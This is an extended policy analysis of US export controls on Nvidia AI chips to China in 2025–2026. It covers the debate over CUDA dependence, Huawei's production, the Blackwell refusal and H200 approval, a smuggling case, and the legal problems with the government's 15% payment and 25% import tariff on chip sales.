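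The Rhodium Group agreed that CUDA was far easier to deploy and maintain. The Institute for Progress reported that Huawei's software was prone to malfunctions that were hard to fix, especially in large clusters, and that Chinese companies trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips.

Others thought the barrier was low. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, recorded after the H200 decision, said that "there is no addiction", that companies had switched within months, and that an AI model could translate code from one system to the other, which he called a trivial task. He may be nearly right about running a finished model. Many AI companies offer their models in a standard form, and engineers need to adapt only a limited number of operations to a new chip. Training a large model across thousands of chips is much harder, because a small fault can waste weeks of work. His point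 about translating code with AI has grown stronger since then, because models have become better at programming.

Huawei has also worked to make switching easier. In 2025 it was reportedly developing software to run programs written for CUDA on Ascend chips. Rhodium compared this to Huawei's phone business, which kept its devices compatible with Android apps while developers wrote new ones for Huawei's own operating system, and then dropped Android in 2024. By September 2026, Huawei's goal was for Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

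CUDA is therefore an advantage for Nvidia, but that doesn't mean it gives the US government power over China. Washington could only use such power by threatening to cut off the chips. It did that in April 2025, and the Chinese government responded by steering companies away from Nvidia. Each threat gives Chinese companies another reason to take on the work of switching.

Chinese developers could also keep using CUDA without buying H20s or H200s legally, because they had older Nvidia chips, rented newer ones abroad and bought smuggled ones. Some of the dependence that Sacks wanted to preserve would therefore have continued under strict controls.

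### Chinese self-sufficiency before and after the controls

China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before Biden restricted AI chips. The first Trump administration made that effort more urgent in 2019 by cutting Huawei off from American technology, and in 2020 it stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. In September 2023, according to Brookings, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made in China.

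The phone is good evidence that controls can push a company to find domestic suppliers. Huawei had been buying from the world's best manufacturer and had little commercial reason to use a worse one until Washington forced it to. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, later said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Rhodium doubted that the H20 reversal would work, but it too thought Biden's controls had "turbocharged" the self-reliance drive.

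For Sacks's policy to work, loosening the controls in 2025 also had to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips again, but the evidence suggests otherwise. Beijing told companies to avoid the H20 after Trump allowed its sale, and it was considering new subsidies for Chinese chipmakers the same week he approved the H200. Sacks himself compared China's aim to the American wish for energy independence. A government with that aim won't abandon it because a foreign supplier becomes friendlier for a while. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations thought neither selling nor renting chips to China would stop the drive, because Beijing was pursuing it for strategic rather than economic reasons.

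Rhodium judged that keeping China dependent had some merit as a strategy and was arguably viable before October 2022. After Washington cut off the best chips that month, Chinese companies had to assume it could do so again.

The debate often conflates two kinds of export control. Restricting finished chips gives Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei, which probably encourages Chinese production. Restricting the machines that make chips limits how many Huawei can produce, whatever the demand. ITIF (2025) argued in May that the United States was "hastening" China's ascent by restricting chips too broadly, but it wanted to keep the controls on advanced chip-making equipment. That position is more coherent than supporting or opposing controls in general. It would leave Huawei short of both customers and machines, provided that Beijing allowed Nvidia to compete.

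Chinese commentators have used the self-sufficiency argument too. In November 2026, during a new dispute over Nvidia's compliance with export rules, experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) said that American pressure could speed up the shift to domestic chips. They may be right, but their statements are weak evidence because Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which has an obvious interest in persuading Americans that controls are useless.

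### What more computing power would do for Chinese AI

The main objection to Sacks's argument is that he concentrates on Huawei and says little about DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other Chinese companies that would use the chips. McGuire considered computing power the one part of AI in which the United States had a large lead. He rated China equal or better in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, Chinese factories would not be able to produce that much computing power in a single year until at least 2028 or 2029.

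The Institute for Progress estimated that without chip sales or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. With unlimited H200 sales, that advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. This range is wide because nobody knew how much China would buy or how soon American companies would use Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic. Even the mildest estimate would cut the American advantage by more than two-thirds.

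Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, objected that sales would help Beijing through its shortage without making it dependent. She told The Wire China that the H20 decision had given China "a bridge between their short term constraints and the long term goal" of self-reliance. Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips to develop their models and serve customers now, then switch to Huawei's when those were ready.

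Some conservatives also objected. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* relayed the concern of some national security figures that the United States was winning the race and would be handing China what it needed to catch up.

Chinese sources support the claim that chips are scarce. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, found that authoritative commentators openly acknowledged a gap in high-end computing. Those who favoured buying the H200 argued that Chinese AI would otherwise fall behind. A company may exaggerate a shortage to excuse its results or win subsidies, but Huawei had no such reason to admit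 in September 2026 that it could not supply enough chips.

It is harder to show that the shortage has held Chinese models back very far. In December 2025, McGuire put them several months behind American ones, and the ChinaTalk speaker, who also opposed the sales, said 12 months at most. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were still only months behind. Supporters of chip sales can fairly ask what the controls have achieved if they have produced such a short lead.

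Part of the answer is that the controls leaked. Nanos and colleagues believe that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips reached China. At 500,000 chips per gigawatt, that would be about 750,000 chips, several times Huawei's estimated output in 2025. Comparing the best models also misses much of the effect of a chip shortage. A laboratory with few chips may still train one excellent model by concentrating them on it, but it will have fewer left for experiments and for serving customers. The controls may have slowed the spread of Chinese AI more than they slowed its best models, and H20s would help most with that spread.

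Nvidia replied that the controls had already done more harm than good. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in December 2025 that three years of "overbroad export controls" had fuelled America's foreign competitors and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. ITIF argued more convincingly that a ban on American chips gave Beijing the protected market it wanted. On this view, the United States should accept some Chinese progress in the next few years to avoid facing a much stronger Huawei later. That trade is reasonable if Huawei's growth depends mainly on sales. But the production figures suggest that it depends mainly on machines and memory, in which case the United States would give up computing power now and get little in return.

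Sacks conceded in the Hewitt interview that people would always argue over where to draw the line between leading and lagging chips. Brandt suggested pursuing his aims by renting the chips to Chinese companies instead of selling them. Nvidia and American cloud companies would both earn money, Chinese developers would keep using CUDA, and Washington could cut off access at any time. She also thought that customers would find it harder to divert computing power they did not own. The administration's new rule of November 2026 instead restricts renting advanced chips to Chinese companies.

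## Blackwell refused and the H200 approved, October to December 2025

Sacks also had opponents inside the administration. In late October 2025 they talked Trump out of offering China a scaled-down version of Blackwell, Nvidia's leading product line. Less than six weeks later Trump approved sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. By the end of that week Sacks had told an interviewer that China did not want the H200.

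### The supporters of strict controls inside the administration

In February 2025 the administration looked more likely to tighten the chip controls than to loosen them. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Trump's officials wanted tougher limits on SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips. Biden had blocked equipment sales to some SMIC plants but allowed case-by-case approval for others, and the officials feared that SMIC would buy tools for a plant eligible for approval and use them in a blocked one. The administration was also considering restrictions on the chips Nvidia designed for China. That month Trump picked Landon Heid for a Commerce Department post overseeing export controls. Heid had worked on China for a House committee and the State Department and was known as a hawk, according to Sinocism's *Trump's recent hawkish moves on China policies and personnel*.

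David Feith's dismissal from the National Security Council in April was one of many. Slattery (2025) reported in *US National Security Council thinned by recent firings, sources say* that the White House had fired at least 20 of the council's officials within weeks. At least 15 of them lost their jobs around the time that the activist Laura Loomer gave Trump a list of people she considered disloyal.

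Chip policy was probably not the main reason for the dismissals. They hit offices dealing with subjects from South Asia to biosecurity, and some came before Loomer's meeting with Trump, according to KSL's *White House national security officials fired, sources say, in Trump's first purge*. Another official who lost his job at the time wrote in Lawfare that Feith, the senior director for technology, was a Trump appointee and a conservative Republican. The dismissals still removed the main White House organiser for supporters of strict controls. An article on Magzter counted them among the strongest signs that conventional China hawks were losing influence.

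In September Trump withdrew Heid's nomination. Chris McGuire, who had left the State Department that summer, called this "very concerning", Freifeld reported.

By October the most prominent opponents of selling Blackwell chips to China were cabinet members who also dealt with Beijing on other matters. They included Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and two officials helping to lead the trade talks, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick had not opposed all chip sales, and in July he had defended selling the H20. Less is known about what Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, advised on Blackwell or the H200.

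### Sacks's defence of 6 October

Jensen Huang started a public quarrel with China hawks in September when he said on the podcast BG2 that people wore the label as a badge of honour but it was really "a badge of shame". *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang should put the nation first*, a conservative reply in the Washington Examiner, called him "badly wrong" and reported that he had also described the hawks as unpatriotic.

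Some of the angriest responses came from Trump's own movement. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, said on his podcast that the police should arrest Huang and that the White House should stop letting him in, according to unwire.hk (2025). Bannon called him an agent of Chinese influence, but Transformer's *Not everyone's happy about Jensen Huang's direct line to Trump* notes that there is no evidence Huang is a foreign agent. Michael Lucci, founder of the group State Armor Action, reminded Huang that many China hawks are Chinese-Americans and other Asian-Americans whom Beijing has persecuted or threatened.

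On 5 October, Bloomberg's *China Hawks Grow Queasy Over Trump’s Push for Deals With Beijing* (2025) described the critics' fear that the administration was sidelining them as the technology industry gained influence and Trump pursued a trade deal. According to 余's Chinese-language account of Sacks's reply, they objected to the renewed sales of Nvidia and AMD chips and worried that Trump would next give ground on investment limits and Taiwan.

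Sacks replied the following day on Bloomberg Television, where he described himself as a China hawk, meaning that he wanted the United States to win the AI race. He said in a clip on Dailymotion that the United States would have won if American technology had 80% of the world market in five years, and lost if Huawei chips and DeepSeek models had that share.

His critics could call themselves hawks just as honestly, but they measured success by how little computing power China had. A chip that Nvidia sells to Alibaba adds to both America's market share and China's computing power, so Sacks and his critics could reach opposite conclusions about the same sale.

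Sacks was more cautious about chip sales to China than his opponents sometimes suggested. He called the issue "a very complicated question". He thought selling the "latest and greatest" chips would help China too much, but selling none would speed up its drive for chip independence. He therefore favoured selling "a deprecated American chip".

He had a weaker case when he accused his critics of hypocrisy. He said the Biden administration had "approved the H20 in unlimited quantities" and that nobody had minded until Trump agreed to the sales. But Nvidia had designed the chip to need no approval. Some members of Biden's National Security Council had wanted to restrict Nvidia's chips for China, Fortune reported, and so had some of Trump's officials in February. Sacks had defended restricting the H20 in April.

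Sacks also defended Huang. He said people had taken the "badge of shame" remark out of context, and asked what Huang's critics had done to help the United States win. He said he could think of no strategic asset more valuable than Nvidia and Huang himself. In 2026 several people around Trump told Transformer that they were uncomfortable with Huang's influence, and described a reluctance to contradict what Transformer called the "Huang and Sacks house view". Most of them spoke anonymously, and some had motives of their own, including jealousy of Huang's access to the president.

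### Nvidia's request for a reduced Blackwell

Huang had said in August that Nvidia was preparing a new product for China. News reports described a scaled-down Blackwell chip called the B30A, and Huang asked Trump to allow sales of such a chip, according to Asia Business Daily's *Trump Considered Allowing Blackwell Exports*.

Nvidia expected to sell $500 billion worth of Blackwells by the end of 2026 without any Chinese orders, and China had brought in less than 6% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to The Wire China. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress thought Nvidia wanted Chinese buyers for a longer-term reason, to become less dependent on Amazon, Google and other large customers that were developing their own chips.

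Khan was one of the main critics of the proposed sale. Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) examined the B30A in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, five days before Trump was due to meet Chinese president Xi Jinping. The chip would have been nearly twice as fast as an H100, by the reported specifications. Nvidia's spokesperson told The Wire China that there was "no product called B30A planned, designed, or produced". This is hard to reconcile with The Information's report, relayed in Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025), that Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers. Khan said his analysis would apply to any Blackwell chip with half the power of Nvidia's best, not only the B30A.

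On his way to South Korea to meet Xi, Trump said he might bring up Blackwell. His advisers objected, according to *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025), which cites unnamed current and former officials. Rubio and others told him that selling Blackwell chips to China would threaten national security by strengthening the country's AI data centres. Greer and Lutnick also opposed the sales. The United States was already preparing other concessions in return for rare-earth magnets. Faced with "nearly unified opposition", Trump did not raise Blackwell at the meeting on 30 October.

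Lutnick's opposition fitted his argument in July for staying one step ahead of Huawei, since a reduced Blackwell would have been several steps ahead.

Greer's public comments were less emphatic than the private advice that Wei and colleagues describe. On the flight home he said that Nvidia would talk to China and see what was possible, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). He also said that Blackwell had not been part of the trade talks and was unlikely to be in future, The Edge Singapore reported. In 2026 he similarly said that the two governments had not discussed chip controls at their meeting in Beijing (The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*). By contrast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called the H20 restriction a negotiating chip in July 2025.

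It is unclear whether Sacks favoured selling China a reduced Blackwell. His statement of 6 October could support either position, because the reduced chip is "less great" than the full version but still belongs to the latest generation. If he did favour the sale, he had few allies among Trump's senior advisers.

The White House soon made the refusal public. In early November Trump said of the most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States" (quoted in Foundation for American Innovation, *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing*, 2025). He can't have meant it literally, because his Commerce Department licensed Blackwell chips for Saudi Arabia and the UAE later that month. On 4 November his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that Blackwell was not for sale to China "at this time". *Nvidia’s Blackwell Not For Sale to China ‘At This Time’* (Clifford, 2025)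 noted Bessent's suggestion that China might get it once it was outdated. Selling it then would have fitted the sliding scale that Sacks defended.

### How the H200 became the compromise

China's refusal of the H20 pushed the White House towards offering a better chip. Two people familiar with the Chinese market told Free Malaysia Today in October that Beijing did not want to settle for the H20, which it thought Chinese companies would soon match. One of them said a reduced Blackwell would still be of interest. Some in the White House saw the H20's failure as a victory for Nvidia's Chinese competitors and "went back to the drawing board", according to Albergotti (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. They hoped the H200 would be powerful enough for Beijing to accept. The former officials who protested to Lutnick in July had warned that concessions would encourage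 China to ask for more.

By 21 November officials were holding early discussions about the H200. Three days later Lutnick told Bloomberg that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would decide for himself (Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025)). Lutnick did not publicly repeat the kind of objection he had reportedly raised to Blackwell. It is not clear whether Rubio and Greer also opposed the H200. Huang met Trump on 3 December and told reporters afterwards that he was unsure whether China would accept the chip (Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025)).

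The best account of the reasoning comes from one unnamed person familiar with the discussions, who spoke to Bloomberg for *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials considered options ranging from a complete ban to flooding the Chinese market with Nvidia's best chips. They chose the H200 because they thought it would keep American buyers about 18 months ahead while drawing Chinese developers towards American technology. They also thought the security risk was low, because Huawei already had systems of comparable performance.

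That last judgement rested on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which officials believed performed as well as the NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The comparison holds on processing performance. CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend 910Cs, each with a TPP of 12,032, for a total of about 4.6 million. The 72 Blackwell B200s, at about 36,000 each, total about 2.6 million. But CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many chips, and China is short of chips. The US estimate of output for 2025, 200,000 chips, would be enough for only about 520 of these systems.

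Bloomberg reported that the officials had also concluded that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, which would answer this objection. That was at least ten times the estimate for 2025 and at least as high as McGuire's deliberately high estimate for 2026. Huawei was still short of chips in September 2026, which suggests that the officials overestimated what its factories could produce.

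The White House's reasons also conflicted. If Huawei could match Blackwell systems and build them by the thousand, American buyers gained little from an 18-month lead in Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies had little need for the H200. If Huawei could not, the H200 would give China something it lacked, and the security risk was higher than officials thought.

### What Trump announced on 8 December

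Trump announced the decision on Truth Social on December 8 (TrumpDailyPosts (2025), in *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25*). He wrote that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China and other countries, and that Xi had "responded positively". The US government would receive 25%. Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, were not part of the deal. AMD, Intel and other American companies would get similar treatment, and the Commerce Department was still working out the details.

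Trump did not say how many chips Nvidia could sell, or what the "conditions that allow for continued strong National Security" would be. A White House official said that the chips would travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review before going on to China, according to LexisNexis' *U.S. to allow Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025). Three days later, Leavitt cited this inspection as evidence that the administration still had "a strict export control regime" (Yang, 2025). An inspection in the United States can confirm which chips are in a shipment but not what a Chinese buyer will do with them.

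Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, argued that approving individual customers would also offer only limited protection, because the US government would struggle to stop chips changing hands inside China. He thought it mattered more that Nvidia still needed licences, because the Commerce Department could limit how many chips each licence covered, set an expiry date, or revoke it. He thought licences for China could come as slowly as they had in the Gulf.

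### The argument over the sale

The administration presented H200 sales as a middle course between selling Blackwells and selling nothing. Nvidia called it "a thoughtful balance". Freifeld and Alper described Sacks as leading the administration's argument that access to American chips would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up.

Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security and National Security Agency official, called keeping China dependent "a delusion", because Beijing would keep building its own industry regardless of which chips it could buy. James Mulvenon, whose research had helped persuade the first Trump administration to sanction SMIC, agreed about Beijing's aims but was less alarmed. He argued that the gains from the sale were likely to be temporary if China did not intend to rely on Nvidia.

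McGuire was more worried about volume. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, he wrote that exports could reach three million H200s in 2026, which would at least triple the computing power China could add from its own factories that year. He found it odd that an administration using tariffs to bring manufacturing home was helping China build what Huang called the "factories of the future".

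The military argument depends less on how many chips China buys, because armed forces could use far fewer than a country's whole AI industry. Michael Horowitz noted in the same collection that China's military was seeking Nvidia chips. He added that many American commanders believed Xi wanted to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, so a short-term gain could matter even if China stopped buying later.

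Another complaint was that Trump got nothing in return for the chips. He had secured a trade truce with Xi in October without offering any chips, and Phillips-Robins saw little sense in handing them over six weeks later. The 25% payment partly meets this objection, but it comes from the chip sales and is not a concession by Beijing.

Phillips-Robins also argued that the H200 decision made it more difficult to apply the controls on chipmaking machines that would have helped Sacks's strategy work. Competition from Nvidia would hurt Huawei most if Huawei also struggled to get these machines, the most important of which come from the Dutch company ASML. Washington had spent years persuading the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to give up Chinese sales for the sake of security, and they would now be harder to persuade.

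### The smuggling case

The same evening, the Justice Department revealed a smuggling case involving the chip Trump had just approved. Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025) appeared a little over four hours after his post. The department had detained two men in Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that had led in October to guilty pleas from the Texas company Hao Global and its owner.

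Prosecutors said the wider network bought H100s and H200s through intermediaries who claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, "Sandkyan", and the paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports the seizure of more than $50 million worth of chips. Prosecutors had not yet proved the charges against the two detained men.

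The two announcements were legally consistent. Exporting an H200 to China without a licence remained a crime, and Trump had promised licences only for approved buyers. But officials described the stakes very differently. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority" and said that whoever controlled them would control AI. Four days later Sacks called the H200 a "lagging" technology.

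### The interview of 12 December

"They're rejecting our chips," Sacks told Bloomberg that Friday. He said the administration had calculated that selling lagging chips to China could take market share from Huawei, but "I think the Chinese government has figured that out". He thought Beijing was keeping the H200 out because it wanted to support and subsidise Huawei (Advisor Perspectives).

He overstated what was known. He said the next day that he had been referring to a Financial Times report, which described limits on purchases, not a ban. Regulators planned to make buyers explain why Chinese chips could not meet their needs, according to Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025). Beijing had neither accepted nor rejected the H200 publicly, and Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly pressing the government to let them buy it.

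If the Chinese government had refused the H200 completely, it would have done the United States little harm, because Chinese companies would have stayed as short of chips as they were under the US controls. But Huawei would have kept its customers, so the approval would not have achieved what Sacks wanted.

Rationing was worse for his argument. A company that has to show Huawei can't meet its needs will buy H200s mainly for needs Huawei couldn't have met, so China would gain computing power while Huawei lost few sales. Phillips-Robins expected roughly this outcome, with Huawei keeping its customers and foreign chips filling the gaps. The plan to weaken Huawei depended on Chinese companies being free to choose Nvidia, and Sacks was now saying their government would not let them.

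He still had other reasons for the sale. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the H200 could earn $10 billion a year in China if Beijing accepted it, and any developers who got the chips would keep using Nvidia's software. These benefits are real but much smaller than the benefit of keeping Huawei from dominating the largest market outside the United States.

The Chinese government also seems to have had little to figure out, since Sacks and Lutnick had explained the strategy on American television in July. Beijing had responded by steering companies away from the H20. The White House had hoped that a better chip would change Beijing's mind. Sacks admitted on 12 December that this might not work, but he continued to defend the decision.

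## The government's share of chip sales, August 2025 to 2026

Trump asked for 15% of the proceeds when he reopened the Chinese market to Nvidia's H20 chip in August 2025, and 25% when he reopened it to the H200 that December. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the law behind the licensing system forbids fees for export licences. Nvidia never paid the 15%, according to its top lawyer, and the government turned the 25% into an import tariff.

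### How Trump and Huang settled on 15%

Trump described the first deal at a press conference on 11 August 2025. He had asked for 20% of H20 sales in exchange for export licences, and Huang had talked him down to 15%, Fortune (2025) reported. AMD reportedly agreed to the same share for its MI308, whose sales the April restriction had also stopped.

Officials showed little sign of having worked out a legal basis first. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors later that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia warned in a filing that a request for the money could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that faced no such demand. Capital Brief reported that Nvidia had some H20 licences by then but had shipped nothing under them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent meanwhile called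 the deal "the model and the beta test" for other industries, according to Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025).

Press reports said that Nvidia had agreed to pay. But on 2 December 2026 Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, told House investigators under oath that Nvidia had refused because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing", according to Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*. Both accounts could be true if Huang agreed a figure with Trump and Nvidia's lawyers then declined to pay without a legal basis.

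Kurt Bardella, a former adviser to the House Oversight Committee, has urged Congress to request the government's legal analysis of its 15% share of chip sales. He wrote in *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Just Handed Congress a Roadmap* (2026) that someone in the government either concluded that the share was lawful "or never asked".

### What 15% would have raised

On $1 billion of H20 sales, the government would have received $150 million and Nvidia would have kept $850 million. At the 20% Trump first demanded, the government would have received $200 million. Because the charge was on revenue, it would have been more than 15% of Nvidia's profit. If the chips had cost Nvidia $500 million to make and sell, for example, $150 million would have been 30% of its profit.

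Analysts thought the arrangement could bring in billions of dollars, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* At the government's 15% share, raising $2 billion would have taken more than $13 billion of sales. That was conceivable in August, since Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s earlier in the year. But Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to 26 October, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million.

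### The legal case against the payment

*Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong 2026) is the most detailed legal critique. Vivian Dong, a former litigator who works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, starts with the Export Control Reform Act, which bars BIS from charging any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that this leaves the payments without a statutory basis, wherever the chips are shipped from.

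The Constitution bans export taxes in Article I, section 9, clause 5, as Tax Notes points out: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may still charge exporters for a service. To tell a service charge from a tax, one federal appeals court looked at whether the amount depended on the quantity or value of the goods, and how closely it matched the service provided. A share of revenue depends entirely on value, not on what it costs BIS to review an application. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that the payment was clearly not a user fee and that he could not see what it was if not a tax.

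The government's best defence on this point is that H20s travel from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States, so nobody exports them "from any State". Cato thought this weakened the constitutional case. Dong concedes that some rulings support the defence, but notes that the Supreme Court has not directly decided the question.

Dong also argues that the payment takes over Congress's power to tax. The Supreme Court has distinguished fees that cover the cost of a particular service from charges that raise general revenue, which need clear authority from Congress. Trump made the payment sound like a charge to raise revenue when he said that, if he allowed the sales, he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something".

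The administration has other possible defences. The Tax Policy Center observed that it seemed inclined to present the government as a business partner of the chip companies. But a partner usually contributes something, and the government contributed permission to sell. BIS could also ask judges to stay out of a national security matter. Dong answers that a lawsuit would challenge only the payment, not the bureau's technical judgements. The export control law blocks most ordinary lawsuits against BIS, but she argues that courts can still act when an agency breaks a clear and specific prohibition. Two earlier challenges to the bureau's authority could not cite such a prohibition.

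### Who could sue

A plaintiff in a federal court must show a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could put right. The chip companies have the most direct claim, but they also need BIS's approval for future sales. Dong lists many others who might qualify:

- **Rival sellers.** Huawei and Cambricon could lose Chinese customers to the newly licensed chips, as could cloud companies that rent out computing power abroad.
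- **AI developers.** OpenAI, Anthropic and others compete with the Chinese companies that would get the chips.
- **Other chip buyers.** Chinese demand could delay their orders or raise their prices.
- **Chinese customers.** They might pay more because of the charge, though Dong thinks they would rather pay than sue.
- **American states.** A payment to Washington lowers a company's taxable profit. If a state taxed profits at 8% and counted a tenth of Nvidia's sales as its own, a $150 million payment would cost it $1.2 million.

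The first three groups would be claiming harm from the licences, so they would have to show that Trump would not have allowed the sales without the money. Dong, writing in January 2026, inferred this from Trump's remarks. Teter's later testimony makes it harder to prove for the H20, since Nvidia received licences and shipped some chips without paying. Customers and states would be complaining about the charge itself, but they cannot have lost anything from a charge that Nvidia did not pay. The 15% charge looks unlawful, but these problems make it difficult to challenge in court. The H200 charge is easier to challenge because importers have to pay it.

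### How the 25% became an import tariff

Trump also bargained with Huang over the government's share of H200 sales. Huang testified on 1 December 2026 that Trump "started at 50 percent", that he himself suggested 15%, and that he accepted 25% when Trump decided on it (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Teter recalled Trump "casting around" and asking how fees of 5, 10, 15 or 25% would affect Nvidia's business. He also testified that the administration wanted more money for the Treasury from H200 sales (Evans 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*).

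Representative Gregory Meeks, who attended Teter's interview, said that Teter had warned that direct payments had no legal basis, and that the administration had then devised the tariff. His account appears in *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (2026), from the newsletter The Intellectualist. heise online's *AI Chips for China*, citing The Wall Street Journal, likewise described the security review of H200s in the United States as a way around the constitutional ban. Chips that enter the country for review are imports, which the government can tax.

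Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026 through a proclamation published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He relied on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The commerce secretary had found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. The 25% duty applied to a narrow group of advanced chips from 15 January.

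The proclamation's main text does not mention China. It exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, public agencies and several other uses, and the commerce secretary can add more exemptions. The law firm White & Case, in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, describes the remaining chips as those not intended for use in the United States. The National Law Review warned companies that import H200s or AMD's MI325X for re-export to China to expect both the duty and the licence requirement.

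The secretary's report reached Trump on 22 December 2025, two weeks after he announced the 25% figure, so the figure probably came from his bargain with Huang and not from the investigation.

For H200s worth $1 billion, the money moves as follows:

1. BIS licenses Nvidia to sell the chips to an approved Chinese customer.
2. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and they travel to the United States instead of directly to China.
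3. US customs charges the importer 25% of their value, so the Treasury receives $250 million.
4. An independent company tests the chips.
5. The chips leave for China, and the Treasury keeps the $250 million.

Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, a refund known as drawback. Trump's proclamation rules out drawback for these chips, since Nvidia could otherwise have sought a refund of most of the duty. The duty is based on the chips' value at the American border, so it equals 25% of Nvidia's Chinese revenue only if the customer pays that value.

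### Whether the tariff solves the legal problem

The government can defend the tariff more easily on two points. Congress has given the president some power over imports, and because customs collects the money, BIS can argue that it charges no fee for the licence. Dong considers this separation artificial because Nvidia cannot use the licence without paying the duty. She also doubts that section 232 covers a tariff that is supposed to reduce American dependence on foreign chips but exempts nearly all the chips Americans use. Trump described the tariff as a share of the sales, saying the United States was "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value".

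But the best defence of the H20 payment is weaker for H200s because they leave for China from American soil, so the ban on export taxes is more likely to apply. Dong compares the duty to a federal tax on marine insurance, which the Supreme Court struck down for policies covering export shipments because insurance was an integral part of exporting. The comparison is fairly close, since Nvidia's chips enter the United States only because the government requires it before they can go to China. The government's chances may depend on persuading a judge that the security review has a purpose of its own.

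| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's opening demand | 20% | 50% |
| Agreed or announced rate | 15% | 25% |
| Legal form | None published | Import duty under section 232 |
| Route of the chips | Taiwan to China | Taiwan to the United States to China |
| Due on $1 billion of chips | $150 million | $250 million |
| Strongest objection | Ban on licence fees | Ban on export taxes |

### Selling permission

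Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected to risking national security to raise revenue, telling the Associated Press in August 2025, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either." Meeks concluded from Huang's testimony that the administration had put security "up for sale". They worried that a chip is just as useful to the Chinese military after Nvidia has paid the Treasury, and that taking a share of each sale gives officials a reason to approve more.

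If a sale is safe enough to allow, it is reasonable for the public to earn something from it, as long as officials settle the security question before they discuss money. Trump's remarks suggest that he treated permission and payment as parts of one bargain. He thought the H20 was obsolete and saw no reason to let Nvidia sell it without paying the government.

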